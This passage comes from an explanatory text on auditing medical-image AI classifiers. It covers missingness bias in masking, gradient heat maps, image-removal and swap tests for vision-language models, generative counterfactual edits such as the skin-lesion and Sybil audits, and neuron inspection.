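All three methods assume that hiding a region only removes its information. But an X-ray with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the squares themselves may change the model's output. Taking more samples does not correct this problem.

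Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this distortion in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out patches of everyday photographs, a convolutional network often changed its prediction to labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "maze", even when the patches covered unimportant parts. They then ran LIME on the network with eight different fill colours. The regions LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those from another colour barely better than random lists would.

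In medical images, the bias can favour one diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that masking irrelevant parts of brain MRI scans pushed a model towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. An auditor using LIME on this model could wrongly conclude that the background contained evidence of a tumour, because masking the background lowered the tumour score.

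The team measured the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class on clean and on masked images:

bias = Σ *q*<sub>c</sub> ln(*q*<sub>c</sub> / *p*<sub>c</sub>)

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of clean images that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q*<sub>c</sub> is the share of masked ones. A value of 0 means that masking leaves the overall mix of answers unchanged. On one of the three medical image collections, the bias was 0.170. For a model that calls half of all clean images healthy, that would be like calling 78% of the masked copies healthy.

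Their correction, MCal, adjusts the model's raw outputs without changing the model itself. It multiplies the outputs by a matrix and adds a constant, both chosen so that the adjusted answer for a masked image matches the model's answer for the clean one. A separate adjustment for each fraction of hidden area works better than a single one. On the collection just mentioned, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, which is equivalent to calling 57% of the masked copies healthy in the same example. The fitting takes seconds, but it requires the raw outputs, which some commercial products do not provide. A conceptual weakness for auditors is that MCal is fitted to reproduce the clean-image answer even when the mask covers the tumour, where a faithful model's answer should change. A low bias after correction shows only that the overall mix of answers is right, so the auditor still has to check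 that hiding the tumour lowers the score.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on masked images. This works well (on the brain scans it reduced the bias more than MCal did), but the retrained network is no longer the one under audit. If the model is a transformer, which processes an image as a list of patches, the auditor can instead drop patches from the list rather than paint them black. Jain and colleagues found that this eliminated the skew on photographs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, recommends a similar technique for transformers and notes that it is still uncommon in medical imaging. But when Sridhar and colleagues dropped patches on the collection where the bias had been 0.170, the bias fell only to 0.150, so an auditor should still measure it after dropping patches.

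A control mask is a safeguard that takes little effort and works with any model. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) blacked out the region in which radiologists had marked a finding, then an equal area elsewhere. In a conventional image classifier used for reference, hiding the marked region changed 6.3% of the correct answers, while hiding an equal area in the far corner changed 0.9%. A control at a matching position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest, changed 2.8%. The corner control exaggerates the contrast because a corner contains little that any model could use.

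### Regions, fill-in and features without a place

The choice of regions also affects the result. A large square that contains both part of a drain and the edge of the lung gets one value for both. Small squares can separate them but require more runs. Hiding a short piece of a long drain may also have no effect while the rest is visible.

The shape of a mask can reveal information. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of image on a plain canvas for a balloon. Similarly, a black strip that covers a chest drain still shows where the drain runs. This may help explain why only 1% of the reference classifier's correct answers changed when Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the marked region in X-rays with an enlarged heart. The radiologists had drawn the box around the heart, so the black rectangle may have revealed how wide the heart was. Blurring avoids hard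 edges, but a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings, which makes the region's effect look too small. Since any choice of mask can affect the result, the auditor should repeat the analysis with different region sizes and fill-ins and distrust any ranking that changes.

Some features are spread across the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint is everywhere. A scanner's noise pattern poses the same difficulty, because if the auditor hides half the image, the other half still identifies the scanner. Shapley values would spread the credit for the noise over all regions, including the lungs, where it would look like legitimate evidence. To test for such a feature, the auditor has to change the whole image, for example by filtering the noise.

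A dishonest developer could build a model so that these methods give misleading results about its use of attributes such as race or sex.

### The smallest sufficient region

An auditor can also look for the smallest part of the image that preserves the model's decision, instead of giving every region a value. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) presents a method that trains a small network for a few seconds on a single image to produce a mask. The training rewards masks that are small, smooth and close to black and white. It also rewards masks that preserve the model's output and internal activity, and that keep the diagnosis the same when random content replaces the hidden area. Because the training uses the model's internal activity, the auditor needs access to the model's weights.

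The team tested the method on breast tissue slides, skin photographs, brain MRI and retinal images. On skin photographs, the masks followed the lesion's outline much more closely than Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, and the model's average confidence rose from 75% on the full image to 93% on the masked one. On tissue slides, it rose from 85% to 96%. Auditors should be cautious about these increases, which the team presents as an improvement, because the training directly rewards confidence in the original diagnosis. If a mask makes the model more certain than the full image did, it has changed the evidence as well as isolating it.

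An image may also contain more than one sufficient region. If either the lung's edge or the drain is enough for the model to diagnose pneumothorax, the smallest mask could show the edge alone and miss the shortcut. In the three-region example, with a threshold of 0.5, the method should find the drain, because the drain alone scores 0.60 and the lung field alone scores 0.30. A drain in the mask is strong evidence of a shortcut, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

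### Gradient heat maps

Many published studies use a substitute that needs less computation. The gradient of a score measures how fast it changes when an input or internal value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes all the gradients. Grad-CAM uses the coarse maps in a network's later layers, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs. It weights each map by the score's average gradient with respect to that map, then adds the maps together to make a heat map of the image. This takes about as long as a couple of ordinary runs but requires access to the network's weights. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reviews about 409 brain-imaging studies and notes that after-the-fact explanations of single predictions, a family that includes these heat maps, predominate in medical imaging.

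A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the image, but reliance concerns what happens when a feature is removed, so a gradient heat map needs testing before anyone treats it as evidence. Some versions average the gradients over noisy copies of the image, which again gives the model unfamiliar inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, found that these averaged maps got worse on everyday photographs after the network had learned to ignore noise.

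Researchers have mostly tested whether heat maps point to the disease. The best-known study, by Saporta and colleagues (2022), used chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists had outlined ten kinds of finding, as *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes. A second group of three radiologists marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. A method scored a hit if the most prominent point on its heat map fell inside the first group's outline. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarises an evaluation of seven methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

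A later evaluation, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), also found a gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists. On 520 findings from the same hospital, Grad-CAM hit the outlined area for 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. On X-rays from Vietnam, Grad-CAM's rates fell to 32.7% and 22.4%, although that set contained a different mix of findings.

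Even a hit may be weak evidence of localisation. The same convolutional network's maps located enlarged hearts 96% of the time on NIH images, but the heart is large and always in roughly the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) therefore compares each predicted box with same-sized copies at other positions, and counts only its advantage over those copies as evidence.

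The larger problem for an audit is that a heat map can highlight the disease without showing that the model relies on it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a widely used collection of brain tumour scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heat map centred on the tumour would not show that a model ignores those parts. A map that misses the disease may also be accurate, because the model may be relying on a shortcut.

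Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that don't need human outlines. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of importance assigned by the saliency map. If the map is good, the model's score should drop quickly. The insertion test adds the pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. But both tests mask the image, so they are subject to missingness bias. In a related test on chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reported a score of 0.594 for Grad-CAM, below the 0.683 for a random mask. This ranking contradicted both the researchers' visual inspection and a second measure, and they advised caution in using the test.

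Some evidence also supports heat maps. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether maps overlapped the disease more than displaced boxes did, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether hiding the highlighted patches affected the output. The classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests, but every medical vision-language model (a model that takes an image together with text, such as a question) failed at least one.

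Detecting a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial signals in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then judged whether three kinds of explanation, including heat maps, would reveal the signal to someone who did not know what to look for. All three were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also suggested reliance on the signal in models that did not use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may do better and offers a way to compare them on this task. Still, an auditor should use heat maps to suggest candidate features and then mask or edit those features to test them. Testing is needed even when a heat map shows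 nothing suspicious.

### Removing the whole image

Vision-language models may answer from the wording of the question, a shortcut that image classifiers don't have. The simplest test for this is to remove the image and measure how much of the performance remains.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading general-purpose models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with the images removed. Three of the benchmarks were medical. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in confident detail, and on medical questions the findings they invented tended towards disease. The percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. A model with 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions would keep more than 60% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

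The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed every leading model and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The questions evidently give away many of the answers, which is a serious fault in the benchmark, but this result does not show that the other models ignored the X-rays.

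An auditor who removes the image and tells the model that it is missing can underestimate how much the model gets from the text. GPT-5.1 did worse when researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked the original question as though the image were there.

Another option is to replace the image with a blank one. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked three medical models 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, first with the X-ray and then with a uniform grey image. MedGemma-4B gave the same answer 66% of the time, CheXagent 71% and MedGemma-27B 85%. MedGemma-27B was also the most consistent when the researchers rephrased the questions, which would have counted in its favour in an ordinary robustness test.

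Such agreement is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a model reads X-rays perfectly, the right answer is "no" for 70% of them, and the model says "no" to any blank picture. Its answers for the real X-rays and the blank pictures would match 70% of the time, even though it relies fully on the image. Lotfinia and colleagues tested three models that did use the X-ray. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the models said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding.

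The main test replaces the X-ray with a real one from another patient, once with the same label for the finding in question and once with the opposite label. A model that uses the relevant evidence should keep its correct answers after the first swap and change them after the second. The difference between the two rates of change measures how well the answers follow the diagnosis. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 100 for a perfect model.

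| Model | Answers changed, same label (%) | Answers changed, opposite label (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Reference image classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

Gemma's difference covers only the cases it answered under both swaps. LLaVA-Med said "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed almost as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it reversed, so it was reacting to the image but not to the disease. The other three vision-language models used the X-ray, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the evidence pointed the other way. Accuracy would not have revealed these differences. A text-only model scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, above both LLaVA-Med and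 Mistral, and 91.8% on a subset in which every finding was present. In a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Masking the marked region gave similar results, changing 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, compared with 15.3% when an equal area at a matching position was masked. For Qwen, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%, which means much of the apparent effect of hiding the disease came simply from hiding part of the image.

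A model can pass the swap test and still rely on a shortcut within the image. If most X-rays with pneumothorax show a drain and most without it do not, replacing an X-ray from one group with one from the other usually changes both the disease and the drain, so a model that detects only drains would do well. To separate the effect of the drain from that of the disease, the auditor has to choose a replacement that matches the original on the suspect feature, for instance by replacing an X-ray that shows a drain and pneumothorax with one that shows a drain but no pneumothorax.

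## Editing images to see what changes the decision

An auditor can reduce missingness bias by replacing the hidden content with something plausible instead of a blank. For example, the edited image would show only lung and ribs where a chest drain had crossed the lung. This is a counterfactual image, a realistic copy of an image with chosen content changed.

A skilled illustrator could edit a few images by hand. To edit hundreds, auditors use a generative model, a neural network trained on a large collection of images to produce new, similar ones.

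### How a generative model edits an image

Many current editing tools are diffusion models. To train one, the developer adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image that resembles the training images.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, edited photographs of the retina with a 1,000-step diffusion model. They added noise to a patient's photograph up to the halfway point, then ran the denoising steps from there. At each step, the diffusion model pulled the picture towards a realistic retina, a classifier pulled it towards the requested diagnosis, and a penalty pulled it back towards the original photograph. The edits could add the small haemorrhages of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused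 by diabetes, to a healthy retina while leaving its blood vessels largely in place. Each edit took about a minute.

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, describe the general problem as finding the edited image *x*′ that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x*′) − λ *p*(*y*′ | *x*′)

where *d* measures how much the edit changes the image's content, *p* is the classifier's probability for the target diagnosis *y*′, and λ sets how much a change of diagnosis is worth. The generative model is needed because a faint pattern of noise, invisible to people, can often flip a classifier. Such a pattern would solve the formula and tell the auditor nothing about medicine.

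When Ilanchezian and colleagues used their ordinary classifier to guide the diffusion model, it often produced lesions that were hardly noticeable. They therefore trained a second classifier to resist invisible noise, and used its guidance to the extent that it roughly agreed with the first classifier's. This produced clear lesions, but the edits partly reflect a network that is not being audited. An auditor who uses the technique should therefore check every finished edit on the audited model alone.

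Auditors use generative models to edit images in two ways. They can let the classifier guide the edit and then look at what changed, which may reveal features nobody had thought to list. Or they can choose an object, such as a lung nodule, edit only that, and run the classifier on the result. Guided editing usually requires the classifier's weights, because the guidance comes from gradients. Editing a chosen object requires only the classifier's outputs, and it is well suited to testing a claim about a specific feature, such as the claim about erasing a chest drain.

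### Five skin-lesion classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used steering to audit five dermatology classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The journal version appeared in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

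Two of the classifiers were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm 2018 was an early version of a product later approved in Europe. The fifth was a smaller imitation of the model that won a melanoma competition in 2020. Developers of several other models refused to share their weights. The two apps' weights were in the installation files, so the team extracted them and rebuilt the networks. Outside auditors can therefore sometimes examine a consumer product's weights as well as its outputs.

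The team trained ten generative models, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection held ordinary photographs and the other held dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument placed on the skin. Each model took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

These models were generative adversarial networks rather than diffusion models. A generator edited images, and a discriminator was trained to distinguish the edited images from real ones. The generator was trained to produce edits that the discriminator would classify as real and that moved the classifier's score into a requested range. It also had to restore the original image from the edited one, which discouraged needless changes.

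An earlier version of the method could mislead an audit because its discriminator compared each edit with real images that had received a similar score from the classifier. If most high-scoring images happened to show a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers even if the classifier did not rely on them. DeGrave and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing the edits with real images of every score.

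They also produced two edits of each image, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Comparing the two edits is safer than comparing an edit with the original. If the generator blurs every image it edits, both edits are blurred, so the blur isn't mistaken for a feature the classifier relies on.

The team discarded pairs whose two images fell on the same side of the classifier's decision threshold, and pairs in which either of two dermatologists saw artefacts. An image stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 192 images, or 960 pairs. The two dermatologists worked independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was the "malignant" one. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words. After 100 pairs each, the team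 grouped their descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to.

| Feature | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Towards melanoma |
| Darker background skin, in ordinary photographs | Towards melanoma |
| Pinker background skin | Depends on the classifier |
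| Brown spots on background skin | Depends on the classifier |
| More textured background skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Hair on background skin | Towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs |

The first two effects match how dermatologists judge lesions. Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier. Its effect had the same direction in all cases but one, which involved a type of image that ModelDerm had never trained on. Some classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks and to a blue-white veil over the lesion, both recognised signs of melanoma.

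Reliance on background features is harder to defend. Pinkness usually affected the whole picture, as a change in lighting or camera settings would. Darker background skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it was most prominent for the competition model, which had trained only on images of light skin. The generator did not separate skin tone from dim lighting, so the edits could not show which one the classifiers were responding to. Either would be a problem, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

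Heat maps would probably not have shown most of this. Su-In Lee, who co-led the project, points out in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that the relevant features in skin images overlap and differ in texture and tone.

The frequency of a difference is an imperfect measure of how strongly the classifier relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues warn that frequency also depends on how many images the feature applies to, what the generator can easily change, and what dermatologists notice. Dermatologists could miss a subtle change that moves the score a lot.

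In a follow-up, the team used ordinary software to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images without changing anything else. Pinker images received more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, which matched the direction of the effect in the dermatologists' notes. But how often they noted pinkness did not correctly rank the models by the size of the effect. They had noted it most often for the competition model, in 42% of its pairs, whereas DeepDerm's scores moved the most, by up to 0.17.

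*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar method, StylEx, which changes one visual attribute at a time and ranks the attributes by their effect on the classifier. Its developers first tried it on tasks with known answers, such as detecting cataracts, where it correctly produced the spoke-shaped opacities that doctors look for. It also showed that thicker eyeliner lowered the predicted level of haemoglobin, a protein in the blood. Women wear more make-up and tend to have less haemoglobin, so the classifier was probably using eyeliner as a sign of the patient's sex. Lang and Cole-Lewis stress that the method generates hypotheses and does not establish causes. An edit can show that a classifier responds to eyeliner, but explaining why requires knowledge of the patients and of how the dataset was created, so the developers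 convened a panel that included doctors and social scientists.

### Removing and inserting lung nodules

Sobieski and colleagues audited Sybil by editing chosen objects in CT scans. Sybil estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single low-dose CT scan. Its developers trained it on data from a large US screening trial. Several later studies confirmed its accuracy but did not establish which features it relies on.

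Doctors estimate the risk mainly from nodules, small lumps in the lung that may be malignant. To remove a nodule, the team erased a small region around it and had a diffusion model fill the gap. The model was trained on random cubes of lung, and nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of a lung, so it nearly always filled the gap with healthy tissue. Everything outside the erased region stayed unchanged.

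A scan with *N* nodules has 2<sup>*N*</sup> versions, one for each combination of nodules kept and removed. The team ran Sybil on all of them and fitted the formula

*f* ≈ μ + Σ φ<sub>*i*</sub> *n*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ φ<sub>*ij*</sub> *n*<sub>*i*</sub> *n*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *f* is Sybil's output before σ converts it into a probability, and *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if nodule *i* is present and 0 otherwise. The background term μ is the output for the scan without nodules, φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the effect of nodule *i*, and φ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the extra effect of nodules *i* and *j* together. An extension of Shapley values to pairs determines the terms.

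Suppose a scan has two nodules. The model's raw output is −4.0 with neither, −3.0 with only the first, −3.5 with only the second, and −1.5 with both. The background then contributes −4.0, the first nodule adds 1.0, and the second adds 0.5. These sum to −2.5, so the pair effect adds the remaining 1.0. In probabilities, the risk is 18.2% with both nodules and 1.8% with neither, so the nodules account for 90% of the predicted risk.

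The formula fitted Sybil's outputs almost perfectly, and Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil treats nodules as separate units whose effects add up. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula must fit exactly when a scan has one or two nodules, whatever the model does. One nodule gives two outputs and two terms, and two nodules give four of each. Only scans with three or more nodules test the full formula, and the larger of the two collections the researchers tested averages about 1.5 labelled nodules per scan.

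The separate terms are still useful. In one false alarm, five nodules supplied 60% of the risk, nearly all of it from a large, dense one that would also worry a radiologist. In a missed cancer, two nodules near the edge of the lung supplied only 11%. In another patient with cancer, Sybil correctly gave a high risk, but the nodules contributed almost nothing in total and the background supplied the rest. The background can contain legitimate evidence, such as emphysema or signs of age, so a small contribution from nodules is not always a fault, but it is worrying when one of the nodules is a cancer.

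The team then applied the same method to other parts of the scan, using the diffusion model to redraw the regions that Sybil's attention mechanism weighted most heavily. In one patient without cancer, half the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes, which record the heartbeat, stuck to the skin of the chest. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that Sybil learned to associate electrodes with serious illness. Confirming this would require counting electrodes in the training scans, and finding out how often electrodes affect predictions would require testing many more patients. In other scans, Sybil responded to what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown and to an enlarged thyroid gland.

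As a control, the team redrew random parts of the lung that contained no nodules and had low attention weights. The effect was close to zero, so Sybil was not simply reacting to the editing.

Inserting nodules tests whether the same nodule has the same effect everywhere. The team pasted a nodule from one patient's scan into another's, added some noise, and let the diffusion model blend it into its surroundings. Too little noise leaves a visible seam, and too much changes the nodule. Two radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules at eleven noise levels, and 30% of the maximum worked best.

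The team inserted each of 20 nodules into each of 12 scans at about 900 positions, making around 200,000 insertions in total. Nodules in the upper lobes raised the predicted risk more than the same nodules lower down, as they do in established clinical risk formulas. The left and right lungs gave equivalent results, which is also correct. But malignant nodules, unlike benign ones, had less effect near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually starts.

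The weaker response near the edge is consistent with the missed cancer described above, which involved real nodules. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that the response weakens because the network pads the borders of its internal maps with zeros, but they did not test this. All the insertions come from 12 scans, so they provide less evidence about patients in general than their number suggests. Distance from the edge explained only 7% of the variation in effect by itself, and 46% once the analysis allowed for differences between nodules.

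### Edits that change more than intended

An edit can isolate the effect of one feature only if it leaves the others unchanged, but generative models tend to change features that occur together in their training data. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a tool of the same name that adds a finding to a chest X-ray in response to a text prompt. Two readers assessed 800 edited X-rays. The requested finding appeared in 89–99% of cases for six of the eight conditions. But an enlarged heart also appeared, unrequested, in 35–50% of the X-rays edited to show nearly every other condition, and in 92% of those edited to show fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies heart failure.

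Cooke and colleagues used the tool to test four chest X-ray models. Adding one finding to an image raised the predicted probability of the others, which they interpret as a sign of shortcuts. That interpretation is sound only if the other findings are absent from the edited image. If the tool also enlarges the heart when it adds a lung mass, a model that reports an enlarged heart is correct. The auditor should have someone label every edited image for all the findings under test, and analyse only the images in which a single finding changed.

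In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured how much editing one feature also changes others. Their diffusion model has seven adjustable settings, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. They moved one setting at a time and used a separately trained network to estimate how much of each feature the resulting images showed. Raising the pigmentation setting increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the blue-white veil by 7.2. Only four of the seven features responded most to their own setting. An auditor should therefore attribute a classifier's response to such an edit to all the changes in the image together.

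The generator can also change colours unintentionally. In its first version, about 80% of the images it made from typical benign and malignant settings had average colours outside the normal range for real images. This happened because the average colour of the random starting noise largely determined that of the finished image. Correcting the noise reduced the share to between 7% and 13%. The classifiers also responded to changes in colour alone, so an uncorrected generator could have made any feature look important.

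When the classifier steers the edit, the penalty for moving away from the original image controls how much else changes. Ilanchezian and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that at the strongest, 27% of their attempts to make a diseased retina look healthy failed to change the classifier's answer. A much weaker penalty allowed edits that removed the lesions completely but also redrew the blood vessels. They chose an intermediate strength, at which 14% of the attempts failed. An auditor who looks only at the successful edits should report how many failed, because the classifier may rely on something else in those images.

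Sobieski and colleagues restricted the edit to a marked region, which guarantees that the rest of the image stays the same. This works for nodules and electrodes but not for lighting or skin texture, which have no boundary.

### Checking whether the edits look real

A model may respond to traces of the editing, such as an unnaturally smooth patch. The usual check is to ask clinicians whether they can tell which images were edited.

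In an odd-one-out test, Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers three retinal photographs at a time, two real and one edited, for up to 20 seconds. The participants identified the edited one 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With an older editing method, which left artificial-looking lines and waves, the ophthalmologists identified the edited image about 90% of the time.

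The same technique did worse on optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section. The ophthalmologists did better than chance for all four diagnoses, and they recognised 66.7% of the diseased scans that the model had edited to look normal. The model had filled in the cavities left by disease but had not restored the retina's normal thickness. Such tools therefore need to be tested separately on each type of image.

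Realistic edits can still be medically meaningless. In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs for retinopathy, and correctly graded 81% of the real ones and 78% of the edited ones. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the team had chosen edited images that most participants in the first test had taken for real, and the sample was too small to exclude a sizeable difference.

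For the Sybil audit, two radiologists looked at 40 small cubes of lung, 20 untouched and 20 with a nodule edited out. Their accuracy was 0.57, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to call everything real. Even if each radiologist judged all 40 cubes, the 95% interval for their 80 answers would run from about 0.46 to 0.68, so they may have been guessing or may have been able to spot the edit somewhat more often than chance.

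Small reader panels are a common weakness of these audits. The dermatology audit and the RoentMod study also used only two readers each, and the RoentMod readers disagreed about whether edits had added emphysema or nodules. Auditors should report each reader's results separately, give confidence intervals, and mix real images in with the edited ones. Cooke and colleagues reported that 93% of their edited X-rays looked realistic, but they showed the readers no real X-rays and acknowledged that the figure may be too high.

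Even with more readers, part of the check has to use the audited model's own scores, because a network can respond to details that no person sees. One test is to redraw regions that should not matter, as in the Sybil audit, and confirm that the score hardly changes. Another is to repeat each edit with different random noise. Sobieski and colleagues did this five times, and the nodules' effects barely changed. The effects varied far more, on average by orders of magnitude, when they instead filled the gaps with various uniform grey values.

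*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative edit for an audit is an image close to the original that the classifier accepts as the target class, even if another edit would look more realistic. It builds these edits from explanations of the classifier's decisions, without a generative model. This is reasonable for exploring what a classifier will accept. But the older retinal method also changed the classifier's answer, and made it almost certain of the new one, by covering lesions with artificial blood vessels. No patient has a retina like that, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier behaves in a clinic.

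### Features the generator cannot draw

Steered edits can reveal only features that the generator can produce. The retinal model produced the small haemorrhages of early retinopathy well, but not the extensive bleeding or laser scars of advanced disease. Its main training set had only 480 images of the two most severe stages out of nearly 47,000, and about 1,500 more from other sources did not make up the shortage. Because the generator never produced laser scars, an auditor who looked only at the edits might conclude that the classifier does not rely on them.

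A low classifier score after editing suggests that the edited image lacks something the classifier needs. When the team requested either of the two severe stages, the classifier's confidence in the requested stage stayed low, in some cases below 0.25. For mild and moderate disease, it was at least 0.85.

Rare shortcuts are especially easy to miss. DeGrave and colleagues note that their audit reveals little about features that seldom appear in the images, such as patches stuck to the skin. The audit could also miss features because the dermatologists could record only differences that they noticed and could describe. For a rare object already listed as a candidate feature, removal is more reliable than steering because the generator has to produce only ordinary tissue. Removal can still fail when the object is large. In the Sybil audit, the few scans with a poor fit usually contained unusually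 large nodules, which were difficult to replace with the diffusion model.

### Trying the audit on models with known answers

These checks all examine the edited images, but Rahman and colleagues tested the whole audit by applying it to classifiers whose training target they knew. For example, if a classifier is trained to detect blood vessels in a lesion, the audit should show that it relies on blood vessels.

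Their first attempt failed. They trained a classifier to separate images with high scores for the blue-white veil from those with low scores, but the audit reported other features. A clear veil is rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images scored above the halfway mark. The high and low groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels, so the classifier had probably learned the vessels, and the audit may have been right.

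The team then paired training images that differed strongly in one feature and hardly at all in the other six. The audit identified the correct feature for all 16 classifiers trained this way, across four features. When another network supplied the labels, the audit was correct for all 12 classifiers on three of the features, and the fourth had too few images to test.

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, from which a classifier can learn nothing about melanoma. The standard statistical test still found a significant positive effect in 13% of cases, because almost any network responds somewhat when an image is edited. A better measure takes the effect of the target feature, subtracts the largest effect of any other feature, and divides by the spread of the classifier's scores on real images. For three of the four features, this measure separated nearly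 all the properly trained classifiers from those trained on shuffled labels.

With these safeguards, the audit supports part of what DeGrave and colleagues found. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. The increase was about four times as large as in the classifiers with shuffled labels, and it remained in the edits where pigmentation changed more than any other measured feature. Altering only the colour of the image also changed the scores. The study did not test hair or skin texture, so the evidence for those still comes from the two dermatologists' annotations.

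Training such controls takes extra work but doesn't require access to the audited model's weights or training data, because the controls are separate classifiers used to test the editing tool and the statistics. An auditor with output-only access to a commercial product can therefore use them.

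## Examining neurons and internal features

Masking and editing change the image without examining the inside of the network. An auditor who has the weights can also record the network's internal activity as it computes a score from an image. A network contains many neurons, units that each compute a number from the input, and some of them respond to things a person can recognise, such as a ruler or a chest drain. Examining these neurons can reveal features that nobody had listed, including ones that a generative model cannot draw.

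### From activity to reliance

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the audit set through the model and record the activity of every unit in a chosen layer. A unit in an image network often has one value for each position in the picture, in which case the auditor keeps the highest value or the average.
2. Find the units that respond to a concept, meaning those whose activity differs most between images with and without it.
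3. Name each unit after whatever the images that activate it most have in common, and check the name on new images.
4. Switch the unit off or alter its activity, run the remaining layers, and record how the output changes.

Only the last step shows that the model relies on a concept; the others show at most that the model encodes it. In the invented pneumothorax model from earlier, steps 1 to 3 would find the number *b* and correctly name it "scanner B" whether its weight was 0 or 1.5. Setting *b* to 0 distinguishes the two cases because it changes the score only if the weight is 1.5.

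If a unit is never at zero on real images, switching it off by setting it to zero gives the later layers an unfamiliar input, which is the internal counterpart of missingness bias. Setting the unit to its average activity disturbs the later layers less. The auditor should also switch off random units in the same layer, for the same reason that masking needs a control mask.

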